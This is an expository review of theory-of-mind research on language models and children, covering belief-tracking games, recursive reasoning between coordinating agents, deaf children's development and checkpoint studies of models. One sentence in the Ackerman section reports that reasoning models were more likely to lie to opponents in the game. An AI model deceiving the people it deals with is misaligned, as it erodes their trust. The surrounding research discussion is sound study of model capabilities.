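Always giving the same answer scores 50%. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, showing each scenario ten times with different objects and containers. Where possible, he ran a model both with written reasoning and with the action as its only output, so it had to decide in a single pass through the network. Ten people also played each scenario once and did well on all four tasks. He recruited them through online channels for people interested in AI alignment and suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average, so he uses their scores only to show that the scenarios are clear.

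Without written reasoning, most older models did no better than chance. Ackerman describes all models older than GPT-5 as failing, although in his detailed results GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge. The best recent models matched people on tasks about others. GPT-5.2-chat, for example, scored 98% both on the teammate's knowledge and on true and false beliefs. Most of the other models did much worse on beliefs than on the teammate's knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 98% on the teammate's knowledge, but only 60% when it had to notice that B was still right even though B had left.

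None of the models did notably better than chance at judging what they themselves knew. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the player leaves, and the other three stay. The player will later have to say what is in the box. Without reasoning, GPT-5 chose to pass, as though the contents could not have changed. With reasoning, it inferred that the others might have moved the apple, and asked B.

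Passing may be reasonable here. Asking B loses half a point but secures a whole one, for a net gain of 0.5. The average gain from passing equals the probability that the apple is still in the box. So asking is better only if the player thinks the apple is probably gone, and a model could reasonably doubt that. But the payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because Ackerman also asked the models directly, with no points deducted: "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?" Six models that had done at least partly well on the tasks about others answered correctly only 61.5% of the time. The same models were right 95% of the time about whether B knew, and 99.7% of the time about what B falsely believed.

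In another control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. Seven models answered both versions without reasoning.

| Task | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53% | 92% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% |
| True or false belief | 64% | 97% |
| Teammate or opponent | 61% | 77% |

These models could evidently choose the right action once they had the facts about who knew what, but they had difficulty getting those facts from the story in a single pass. For the player's own knowledge, though, the list also includes a reminder that "things can happen while you are out of the room", which the models had failed to consider. Six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement with the list, so choosing the action is a separate skill that some models lack.

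With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Reasoning helped most when the right choice was to withhold a message. In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag while everyone is watching, and then B and C leave. B will have to say what is in the bag. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With reasoning, it first planned to help B, then reviewed the story, recognized that B already knew, and sent no message. Models that reasoned were also more likely to lie to their opponents.

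Reasoning didn't always help models track the player's own knowledge. They tended to fail when they kept calling themselves "you", as the story does, and to succeed when they switched to "I". This is only a correlation, and DeepSeek-R1 failed in at least one case after making the switch.

### How far the likeness to children goes

A model that tells B about the orange is somewhat like a three-year-old who names the box, in that both seem to give out information without holding it back. Young children, like the models, can also fail to recognize when they lack information. In 2012, Michael Rohwer, Daniela Kloo and Josef Perner showed children two toys and then put one of them in a box without letting the children see which. Only children over five reliably said that they didn't know which toy it was. When the children had seen no toys beforehand, even three-year-olds admitted that they didn't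 know.

Younger children are sensitive to uncertainty, however. Leckey (2024) notes in *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring* that two-year-olds look back and forth more often when a choice is hard, and respond faster when they are right. Between the ages of three and four, children can report how confident they are with some accuracy. The children with the two toys may not have understood what it takes to know something. They had an answer in mind because they had seen the toys, and they mistook having an answer for knowing.

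The models may make the same mistake for a different reason. A story usually mentions whatever matters to the plot, so a model trained on stories may treat anything the text doesn't mention as unchanged. That is safe for a reader, but a player who has left the room can miss changes. It would also explain why the same models do so well on B, since the story describes the changes that B misses.

The similarity in withholding answers is also superficial so far. Carlson and Moses could connect children's mistakes about beliefs to self-control because the same children had trouble saying "day" when shown the moon. Nobody has shown that the models that send needless messages also fail at unrelated conflict tasks like this one. The remedies also differ. Telling young children outright what Sally believes helps them only somewhat, whereas the list brought the models close to a perfect score on true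 and false beliefs.

Ackerman also made the stories longer. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect on models without reasoning, but extra changes in what someone knew or believed lowered these models' scores on the tasks about others. He suggests that they hold mental states in something like a limited working memory. The result is good evidence that they track knowledge and don't just react to the length of the text, but weaker evidence of a human-like memory, because almost any procedure makes more mistakes when it has more steps.

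### What speed costs

A record of registrations is fast because it leaves things out. Agent A's entry for B will be right most of the time, but wrong if B knows the file under another description or if someone has told B about the move. Written reasoning can deal with such cases, but it takes too much time and computing power for A to use it before every small action. The extra text can also mislead. In Ackerman's longer stories, irrelevant events sometimes confused models that reasoned, though the same events had hardly affected models without reasoning.

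The list in his second control suggests a compromise. A program could keep the record of who knows what and show it to the model before each action, so that the model only has to choose. This works as long as the program knows who saw each event and the model is good enough to use the list. A should switch to written reasoning when the record is doubtful or before it does something it can't undo.

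A also needs an entry for itself. The table for Sally and Anne had a column for where the marble really is, which the system could fill in because it saw everything. An agent that has been busy elsewhere has no such column. All it has is its own last observation, which may be as out of date as Sally's. It should record when it last looked at a thing and who could have changed it since, and look again if

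chance of being out of date × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

In the game, a player loses one point for a mistake and half a point for asking, so she should ask only if the chance of a change is above 50%. Rereading a settings file takes a fraction of a second, so A should do it almost every time. Interrupting a person to ask whether she has changed her mind is much more disruptive, so A should do it only when a mistake would be hard to fix.

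## Beliefs about beliefs, and how deeply to reason about a partner

Suppose agent B has read in a log that agent A moved the settings file. A doesn't know that B has read this, so A is about to send B a message that B doesn't need. To predict this, B has to represent what A thinks B believes, which is a second-order belief. To include such beliefs, the table for Sally and Anne would need an extra column for each agent's view of each other agent.

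### The ice-cream van

In 1985, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer tested children's grasp of second-order beliefs with a story, which *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) retells. Mary and John see an ice-cream van in the park, and the ice-cream man says he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then decides to leave and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know that they met. The children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The right answer is the park, even though Mary knows the van is going to the church.

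Perner and Wimmer found that six- and seven-year-olds could answer this, but the age depends on the story. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) say children pass the original at about seven and a later version at about five. The later version has fewer characters and scenes, and gives children feedback on the questions along the way. They cite success rates of about 65% by age seven and 100% by eleven.

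In their own study, 59 Italian children aged five to eight heard new stories about characters who wanted to get or avoid something, and whose beliefs were true or false. Only the older children did better than chance, which Bianco and colleagues set at 50%, and only when the belief was true and the character wanted to get something. When the belief was false, all age groups scored below 50%. The 50% baseline understates how well the children did, because a child scored a point only if she also answered two control questions correctly, so pure guessing would have produced much less than 50%.

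Language seems to help with second-order beliefs. *Children's first and second-order false-belief reasoning* (2014) reports that seven-year-olds passed a verbal task but failed an equally complex one that used little language. The early infant studies had suggested the reverse for first-order beliefs.

### What five-year-olds get wrong

A child who wrongly says that John expects Mary at the church may be thinking of where the van is or of where Mary thinks it is. In *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) used stories with a third location to tell these mistakes apart. In one, Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla then moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she doesn't notice him. Later, when both are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. Children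 are then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

| Answer | What the answer describes | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| TV stand | where the chocolate is (zero-order) | 28% |
| Toy box | where Murat thinks it is (first-order) | 51% |
| Drawer | where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is (second-order) | 17% |

The children were 72 Dutch five- and six-year-olds. They answered 17% of the second-order questions correctly, while guessing among three places would have given 33%, so most of them were making a systematic mistake. They had followed the story, since they correctly answered 95% of the control questions and 81% of the questions about where Murat would actually look. The 17% is a little too low because the analysis left out seven children who answered both of their second-order questions correctly. Including them raises the figure to about 25%.

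Before the experiment, Arslan and colleagues had built two computer models of a child who hears such stories repeatedly and learns only whether each answer was right. Both models start with the zero-order strategy, which is to name the real place. In the reinforcement-learning model, each strategy has a score that falls after a wrong answer. Once the zero-order strategy's score has dropped to the level of the first-order one, the model alternates between them more or less at random. The instance-based model stores strategies as memories and uses the strongest. When a strategy fails, the model strengthens the strategy one order higher. It therefore gives mostly first-order answers for a long time, until second-order answers catch up at around the 26th story and replace them completely by about the 50th.

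The children's mistakes fit the instance-based model better, but it predicted no zero-order answers at this stage, and these made up 29% of the mistakes. The experimenters also always asked where Murat would look before they asked what Ayla thought, so some children may have repeated their first answer. In an earlier study of children from low-income preschools, 60% of the answers were zero-order. Whichever model is right, stories with three places are useful for testing machines, because a wrong answer shows how far the machine's reasoning got.

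### The recursion

Both models follow the same rule for answering a question with order *k*: work out whose mind the question is about, and answer as if that person reasoned with order *k* − 1. An agent can choose its own actions in a similar way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define this for two agents with a shared goal:

π₀(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

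πₖ(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a, âₖ₋₁)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is one of the agent's actions, and Q is the reward the agent can expect from then on. "Argmax" picks the action that makes Q largest. A zero-order agent ignores its partner's mind and treats the partner as part of the situation. An agent of order *k* first predicts âₖ₋₁, the action that a partner of order *k* − 1 would take, and then chooses the best response to it.

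Order means something slightly different here than in the ice-cream story. Both agents see the same situation, so neither can have a false belief about it. Here, order is only the number of times one agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's. A first-order agent in this sense might still fail the Sally-Anne task.

Economists call this recursion level-k reasoning and have studied it with guessing games. In one, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down towards 0. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong estimated that, across a range of games played only once, people take about 1.5 of these steps on average. A player who reasons all the way to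 0 will usually lose to one who correctly guesses how far the others will go.

People can reason more deeply than this when they have cause to. *Socially smart software agents entice people* cites evidence that people don't spontaneously use second-order reasoning in strategic games. But de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015), in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, found that people use it when they negotiate with software that also uses it. Practice also helps, according to *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games* (2018).

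### Planning around another agent's beliefs

In practice, agents often see different things and don't know how their partners reason. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) developed the interactive POMDP for such cases. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent. Like the student looking for lunch, it updates its beliefs after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time.

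Their example is a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger, which loses the agent 100. The agent can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. If only the next move counts, opening a door is better than listening once the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure the tiger is there, and a second makes it 97% sure, so it should then open the right-hand door.

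Now a second agent faces the same doors. Whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random door, so earlier growls are no longer evidence of where it is. A creak signals, with 90% accuracy, that the other agent has opened a door. Suppose our agent hears a growl from the left, listens again, and hears another growl from the left along with a creak. In an ordinary POMDP, the other agent is treated as noise, with, say, a 20% chance of opening a door each turn. The creak raises this chance to 70%, which leaves our agent slightly less than 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, so it should listen again.

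An interactive POMDP replaces the fixed 20% with a model of the other agent. If both agents started at the same time with the same payoffs, the other had heard only one growl when it made its last move, and a sensible agent doesn't open a door after a single growl. The creak was therefore a false alarm, and our agent can open the right-hand door with 97% confidence.

Formally, agent *i* is uncertain about a pair of things:

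ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

S is the set of possible physical states and Mⱼ is the set of possible models of the other agent, *j*. A model of *j* can include *j*'s beliefs about the physical state and the possible models of *i*. So *i* may be uncertain about what *j* thinks of *i*, about what *j* thinks *i* thinks of *j*, and so on without end. After every turn, *i* has to estimate what *j* did, what *j* observed and how this changed *j*'s beliefs.

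Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define a version that stops at a chosen level, because no computer can finish an endless calculation. At level 0, the agent treats the other agent as noise. At level 1, it considers level-0 models of the other agent, and so on. With M models at each level, planning at level *l* means solving roughly Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. Each can be extremely hard to solve exactly, and when the game has no end, no algorithm can do so for every POMDP.

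Approximations reduce the computation this takes, but they have drawbacks. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) tracks a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level, but this doesn't reduce the number of possible plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the environment is fully observable, so it can't represent an agent that is wrong about where something is. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) simulates a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines runners who are avoiding a simpler, imagined chaser. If it considers 50 routes for itself and 50 runners for each route, it has to simulate 2,500 runners for every move.

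A language model can answer a nested question without enumerating models in this way. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), cites work in which language models did better than people on sixth-order questions. For such models, the harder problem may be deciding how deeply to reason about a particular partner.

### Why two first-order agents collide

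Mu and colleagues studied this problem with agents built on Llama 3.3, a language model. In their simplest game, two agents choose between two options, here red and blue, at the same time and without communicating. Each gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. There are 15 rounds, so the maximum is 75 points. In the version with one round of memory, an agent knows only what its partner chose last time. The researchers start every game from a failure, for example with both agents having just chosen red. What an agent does next depends on its order:

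- A zero-order agent sees that its partner chose red, so it switches to blue.
- A first-order agent expects its partner to switch to blue, so it stays with red.
- A second-order agent expects its partner to stay with red, so it switches to blue.

When two first-order agents meet, each stays with red and waits for the other to switch. They score nothing, and because nothing has changed, they make the same choice in every later round. Two zero-order agents both switch to blue, then both switch back, and also never score. But if a zero-order agent plays with a first-order agent, only the zero-order agent switches, and both then keep their colours for the rest of the game.

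Mu and colleagues also tested a version in which agents see how often their partner has chosen each option, and two kinds of task in which fewer steps are better. In one, the agents have to get past each other in a narrow grid within 30 steps. In the other, they have to cook and deliver onion soup within 100 steps.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, one-round memory | Points, running counts | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, cooking |
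|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16 | 30 | 95 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 7 | 49 |

Two agents that chose by coin toss would average 37.5 points in the colour game, so the mismatched pairs would have scored higher by choosing at random. A stronger language model wouldn't solve this, because two first-order agents collide more often when they follow their rule more reliably.

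Mu and colleagues conclude that partners coordinate best when they are one order apart. This is a little too specific for the game with one-round memory, where a second-order agent acts exactly like a zero-order one. Partners coordinate in that game when one switches and the other stays. By the same logic, a third-order agent would stay, so it would coordinate well with a zero-order partner even though they are three orders apart.

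The match matters less when more than one response works. With a third colour and more random outputs from the language model, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66 points in the one-round version, and pairs one order apart scored between 47 and 74. The researchers made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

### An agent that adjusts its depth

An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can estimate it from the partner's choices. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent repeats three steps:

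1. It predicts the partner's next action three times, as if the partner were zero-, first- or second-order.
2. It trusts the order with the fewest wrong predictions so far, and chooses the best response to that prediction.
3. It observes what the partner actually does and adds one error to every order that predicted wrongly.

This method is called Follow-the-Leader. A variant called Hedge gives each order a weight, divides the weight by about 2.7 after every wrong prediction, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. These are the average scores in the colour game with one-round memory:

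| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 75 | 73 |
| First-order | 70 | 70 |
| Second-order | 75 | 73 |
| A copy of itself | 0 | 68 |

Follow-the-Leader loses 5 points with a first-order partner because it guesses its partner's order wrong once. At the start all three orders have zero errors, and the agent apparently assumes a zero-order partner by default. It therefore stays with red, as its partner does, and then corrects itself.

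The correction never works when an agent is paired with a copy of itself. Both agents assume a zero-order partner and stay with red. Both then conclude that their partner is first-order and switch to blue. They keep revising their estimates in step and never choose different colours. Two copies of Hedge avoid this because they choose randomly and eventually pick different colours. Developers who run several copies of one agent may therefore find that the copies cannot coordinate, even if the agent adapts well to other partners.

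The adaptive agent is designed for zero-shot coordination, or working successfully with a partner it has never encountered. In the cooking task, Mu and colleagues paired different kinds of agents. The adaptive agents needed about 48 or 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of a fixed order. A conventional neural network that had learned the game by playing with a population of partners also needed only 49. The adaptive agent's main advantage over this network is that it needed no training on the task.

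### When greater depth pays

Coordinating on a colour only requires reasoning to the right depth, but in a negotiation, where interests partly conflict, reasoning one step further than the others can bring an advantage. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) simulates such negotiations with Colored Trails, a game in which players need chips of certain colours to cross a board to their goals. Two players, the allocator and the competitor, each offer to swap chips with a third, the responder, who accepts the offer that is better for her, or neither.

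In one example, the allocator's offer would raise the responder's score by 60 points and the competitor's offer would raise it by 55, so she accepts the allocator's. If the allocator can predict the competitor's offer, he knows how generous he has to be. A second-order allocator also considers that the competitor may be predicting his offer in the same way.

The zero-order players in these simulations learn from experience which offers the responder tends to accept, so they are a tougher comparison than an agent that never learns. When the board, chips and goals were the same in every game, theory of mind added little to what players could learn this way. It helped more when these changed from game to game, because past offers were then a poor guide to new ones, but a player who understood the others' goals could still work out what they would do.

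In earlier simulations by the same group, two players took turns making offers without knowing each other's goals. First-order reasoning had only a limited benefit, but second-order reasoning had a large one. A partner can learn something about what a player wants from the player's offers, and a second-order player can choose offers with this in mind.

### Messages and conventions

Mu and colleagues' agents have to guess each other's order because they can't communicate and haven't agreed on anything in advance. If one of them could say "I'll take red", the game would be solved in the first round. Two copies of the same agent might both say it at once, so a fixed rule is safer, such as giving red to whichever agent started first. Similarly, drivers who meet on a narrow road keep to the side their country prescribes, so they don't have to predict which way the other will swerve.

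Agents can rely on a rule only if both sides know it, and on a message only if the listener can trust it. The competitor in Colored Trails would gain nothing by truthfully announcing his offer in advance. Coding agents on one team usually don't have conflicting interests, so their developer can often replace second-order reasoning with better records. If the log showed who had read each entry, A could see that B already knew about the settings file, and B wouldn't have to work out what A thinks.

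## Learning about minds from language

An agent can learn from a message what a particular partner believes. A learner may also pick up from language the more general fact that people have beliefs and act on them. It is hard to tell how much children learn this way, because the people who talk to them also play with them, help them and make mistakes in front of them. The role of language may be easier to isolate by studying some deaf people, who grow up with all of this except the talk, and language models, which learn from almost nothing but text.

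### Deaf children and their parents

At least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who rarely know a sign language when the child is born. The child sees what people do but misses most of what they say. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) describes an influential 1995 study in which Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a version of the Sally-Anne task to deaf children of normal intelligence aged 8 to 13. Of those from hearing families, 65% failed. According to OECS, such children may be teenagers before they pass tasks that hearing preschoolers pass, though the delay is shrinking as more deaf children get cochlear implants early.

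Deaf children of deaf parents are as deaf as other deaf children, but someone signs to them from birth. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 97 studies, 88 of which compared deaf and hearing people. Hearing people did better in 57 of the 88. The other 31 found no difference or mixed results. In ten of these, the deaf participants had deaf parents who signed, and another eight tested children who had received implants early. Deafness itself therefore doesn't seem to cause the delay in theory of mind.

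The evidence is uneven. Martín and colleagues judged about half of the studies to have a high risk of bias. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* also describes a study in which a few native signers did no better than other deaf young adults on questions about double bluffs, sarcasm and second-order beliefs. However, the questions were probably written, which may have put some of the signers at a disadvantage.

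It is also unclear whether deaf parents help by signing or by the way they interact with their children. Deaf parents use sight and touch to get a child's attention, and keep it for longer. Hearing parents who learn to sign have had mixed results, and one study in the review found no significant link between how well they signed and how their children did. What parents talk about may matter too. In another study, the deaf children with low false-belief scores had mothers who used fewer words for mental states.

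*False belief understanding in deaf children* (Meristo, Surian and Strid, 2024) found that four- to eight-year-olds with cochlear implants did better than chance on a spoken false-belief story but not on two tasks without words. This counts against the idea that deaf children understand beliefs and just have trouble with the wording of the test. Taking the language out did not help these children, and may have removed something they relied on.

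### Adults without a shared language

In the late 1970s, a school in Managua, Nicaragua, brought together deaf children who had no sign language, and they began to create one. Later pupils learned it from them and made it richer. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adolescent and adult signers for two years. The false-belief task used few words. As Scientific American describes it, a series of pictures shows one boy moving a toy while a second boy is out of the room. The participant then picks the last picture, in which the second boy looks either where he left the toy or where it is now.

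Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the task, despite decades of dealing with other people. Over the two years, those whose language improved also got better at the task. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups, because it shows change within the same people. But people learn new signs by talking with others, so the improvement could have come from the signs or from the conversations.

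Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four Nicaraguan adults with even less language. These homesigners, aged 26 to 35, had never joined the deaf community, and each used gestures invented at home with hearing relatives. The study compared them with six signers from the first group of pupils and eight hearing Spanish speakers with very little schooling.

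The homesigners could say what someone across the table saw on the other side of a card, and how an object looked from there. They did as well as the other groups on the false-photograph task, which requires remembering a scene that has since changed, but they did worse on false beliefs, though some people in the other groups failed too. Forgetting where things had been is an unlikely explanation, given the photograph result, and so is lack of schooling, since the Spanish speakers had hardly any. However, the study included only four homesigners.

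Begby objects to calling any of this a social impairment. People with delayed language manage friendships, work and family life, which he considers better evidence of their social abilities than a puzzle about a moved object. Gagne and Coppola agree that homesigners are sociable and show no such impairment. Both the tests and everyday life fit a narrower conclusion, that people without much language can deal with others well but find it hard to work out what follows from someone's false belief.

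### Words, grammar or conversation

Begby lists three ways language might help children learn about minds. It gives them words such as "think" and "believe" for mental states, which nobody can see. Its grammar lets a speaker put one statement inside another. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" can be true when "the marble is in the basket" is false, so a child who masters such sentences has a way to represent a false belief. Finally, children repeatedly find in conversation that other people know different things, disagree and misunderstand.

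All three predict that children with better language will do better on false-belief tasks, and they do. In 2007, Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack combined 104 studies of children under seven and found a moderate to large correlation, which remained after they controlled for age. Early language also predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language.

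Training studies can separate the explanations. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg taught preschoolers to use sentences with one statement inside another, and the children improved on false-belief tasks they had not practised. Children who practised relative clauses ("the boy who...") did not improve on those tasks. That same year, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello showed deceptive objects, such as a pen that looks like a flower, to some of the three-year-olds in their study.

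| Training | Better at false belief? |
|---|---|
| Deceptive objects, with almost no talk | no |
| Talk about what the objects seem to be and are, without words like "think" | yes |
| Sentences with one statement inside another, without deceptive objects | yes |
| Both the talk and the sentences | yes, most of all |

Grammar and conversation each helped without the other, so neither can be the only route. Seeing a misleading object without talking about it did not help, just as a lifetime of watching people was not enough for the homesigners.

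Another result suggests that grammar is not the whole explanation. German uses the same construction for "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed" as for "Mother thinks that...", but in 2003 Josef Perner and colleagues found that German children understand the sentences about wanting much earlier. So the idea of thinking must make the other sentences harder. Grammar may still help children understand that idea. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites studies of deaf children with delayed language in which both vocabulary and understanding of this kind of sentence predicted false-belief scores, even on tasks that used hardly any words.

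### What 41 language models learned

In pretraining, a language model gets far more vocabulary and grammar than any child, along with plenty of written conversation and stories, but nobody replies to it. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that *Little Red Riding Hood* depends on a false belief about who is in Grandmother's bed, and suggest that fiction works as a huge training set for theory of mind.

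To measure how much a model can learn about minds from language, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with downloadable weights on 192 short passages made from 12 stories. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David watches her in half of the versions and is out in the other half. The passage stops just before its last word, after either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers counted whichever of "garage" and "fridge" the model rated more probable as the next word as its answer.

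Only 14 of the models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average model was right 56.4% of the time, the best model 74.5%, and people 82.7%. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

Trott and colleagues also tested how well the models' probabilities predicted people's answers. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation between passages. Noise in the human data is one reason the figure was not higher, since 613 people answered one passage each, or about three per passage. In a second analysis, which is less affected by this noise, adding whether the character had seen the move improved predictions of the human answers for every model. People evidently got something from that fact that the models had not fully learned from text.

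The word "thinks" had a different effect, making both people and models choose the old location more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get", even when David had watched the move. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, so text statistics are enough to explain it. This is probably because a speaker who agrees with David would usually say that he *knows* where the wine is, so "thinks" hints that he may be wrong.

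These results concern what text can teach models of this size. They don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do, which Trott and colleagues left out because their developers don't disclose their training methods. Those models are far stronger. The best models in Ackerman's game, for instance, made almost no mistakes about beliefs.

### Watching a model learn

A finished model doesn't show the order in which it learned things, so researchers need checkpoints, which are copies the developer saved during training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same 192 passages to checkpoints from two families of open models, Olmo 2 and Pythia. Researchers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and model size in parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

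| Model | Parameters | Tokens in main training | False-belief task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | at chance |
| Olmo 2 | 1 billion | 4 trillion | at chance |
| Olmo 2 | 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | improves late |
| Olmo 2 | 13 billion | 5 trillion | improves late, and most |

Neither model size nor the amount of training data was enough without the other. The largest Pythia model is nearly as big as the largest Olmo 2 model here but was trained on much less text, while the smallest Olmo 2 model was trained on plenty of text but is small.

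Rivière and colleagues then tested whether the 13-billion-parameter model could follow the facts of each story. They ended passages with unfinished sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" or "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". The model generally got these right earlier in training, and more often, than sentences about beliefs. One would expect this order if the model worked out beliefs from events.

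Other results don't fit that picture, because the model made mistakes that a belief table with a column for each person would not produce. It never learned to say who had put the object in its original place. It kept naming the person who moved it later, even though it tracked the first person's beliefs best. It also got the mover's beliefs wrong. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it preferred "garage", although Marta had just carried the wine to the fridge. This preference was stronger when David had missed the move, as if Marta had missed it too.

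### The pull of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran a parallel study with the same passages. They searched Olmo 2's training data for the passages and found none, so Olmo 2 had not memorised the answers. The effect of the wording is easier to see if their accuracy figures are converted into how often each model, at the end of pretraining, chose the first location (the garage, in David's story). A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when David missed the move and 0% of the time when he saw it.

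| Parameters | "goes to get": missed it | "goes to get": saw it | "thinks": missed it | "thinks": saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion model was correct 94% of the time on false beliefs with "thinks", but it usually gave the same answer when David had watched the wine go into the fridge. What he saw changed its answers by only 13 percentage points with "thinks", compared with 44 points with "goes to get". The model did take account of what he had seen, but "thinks" removed most of this effect. Testing only false beliefs with "thinks" would therefore have suggested that the model had nearly mastered the task. The 32-billion model was better with both wordings, but it still gave the wrong answer most of the time when David had seen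 the move and the sentence used "thinks".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also showed that the word's effect inside the model causes these answers. They recorded the internal activity of a post-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of 11 stories and took the difference. When they added this difference to the model's activity as it read the "goes to get" version of the twelfth story, the model became better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, as if the sentence had contained "thinks". Subtracting the difference from its activity on true-belief passages with "thinks" improved the answers.

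Across the 17 models in the study, post-training to follow instructions weakened the effect of the wording, while further training to reason strengthened it. The second finding is weaker evidence against reasoning training than it seems, because the test measured only the probability of the next word, so the models could not write out the reasoning they had been trained to do.

A builder who asks agent A "Where does B think the settings file is?" may run into the same problem. A may answer that B will look in the old folder, even though B saw the file move. To check for this, the builder can ask the question in both wordings and include cases where B's belief is correct.

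### Is it the order in which children learn?

The two checkpoint studies allow only a partial comparison with children.

| Ability | Children | Olmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | speak in sentences well before they pass false-belief tasks | over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens; reliably above chance on beliefs only after at least 300 billion (7-billion model) |
| Where things are | answer nearly all control questions correctly, even at ages when they fail on beliefs | mostly right before beliefs |
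| False belief | consistently wrong at three, then gradually better | late, and only in the larger models |
| True belief | easy for a child who just names the real place, but many four- and five-year-olds fail some versions | the 13-billion model gets suddenly worse late in training if the sentence contains "thinks" |
| Desires, differing beliefs, knowledge access, hidden emotion | the other four steps of the five-step scale | not tested |

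In the true-belief row, both children and the model get worse at the easy problem around the time they get better at the hard one. The model's drop on true beliefs with "thinks" came with a jump on false beliefs with "goes to get", and a growing tendency to choose the first location would produce both changes. The choice between "look" and "think" made no difference in Wellman and colleagues' pooled data on children, so the children's mistake probably has another source, perhaps the shortcut that Fabricius and colleagues describe.

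The rest of the order is weak evidence that children and models learn in the same way, because almost any learner would pick up common and simple patterns first. Every sentence a model reads gives it practice in grammar, many give it practice in keeping track of things, and few depend on somebody being wrong. A false-belief story also contains the plain facts, so a system that loses track of the wine can hardly answer correctly about David except by luck or a shortcut.

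The amount of language differs too. A four-year-old has heard some tens of millions of words at most, and 300 billion tokens is thousands of times as much. Van Duijn and colleagues take this as a sign that similar scores don't imply similar computations. Children also learn from what they see and do, but so did the homesigners, who still struggled with false beliefs. Children may therefore learn from so little language because they can connect it with what is going on around them.

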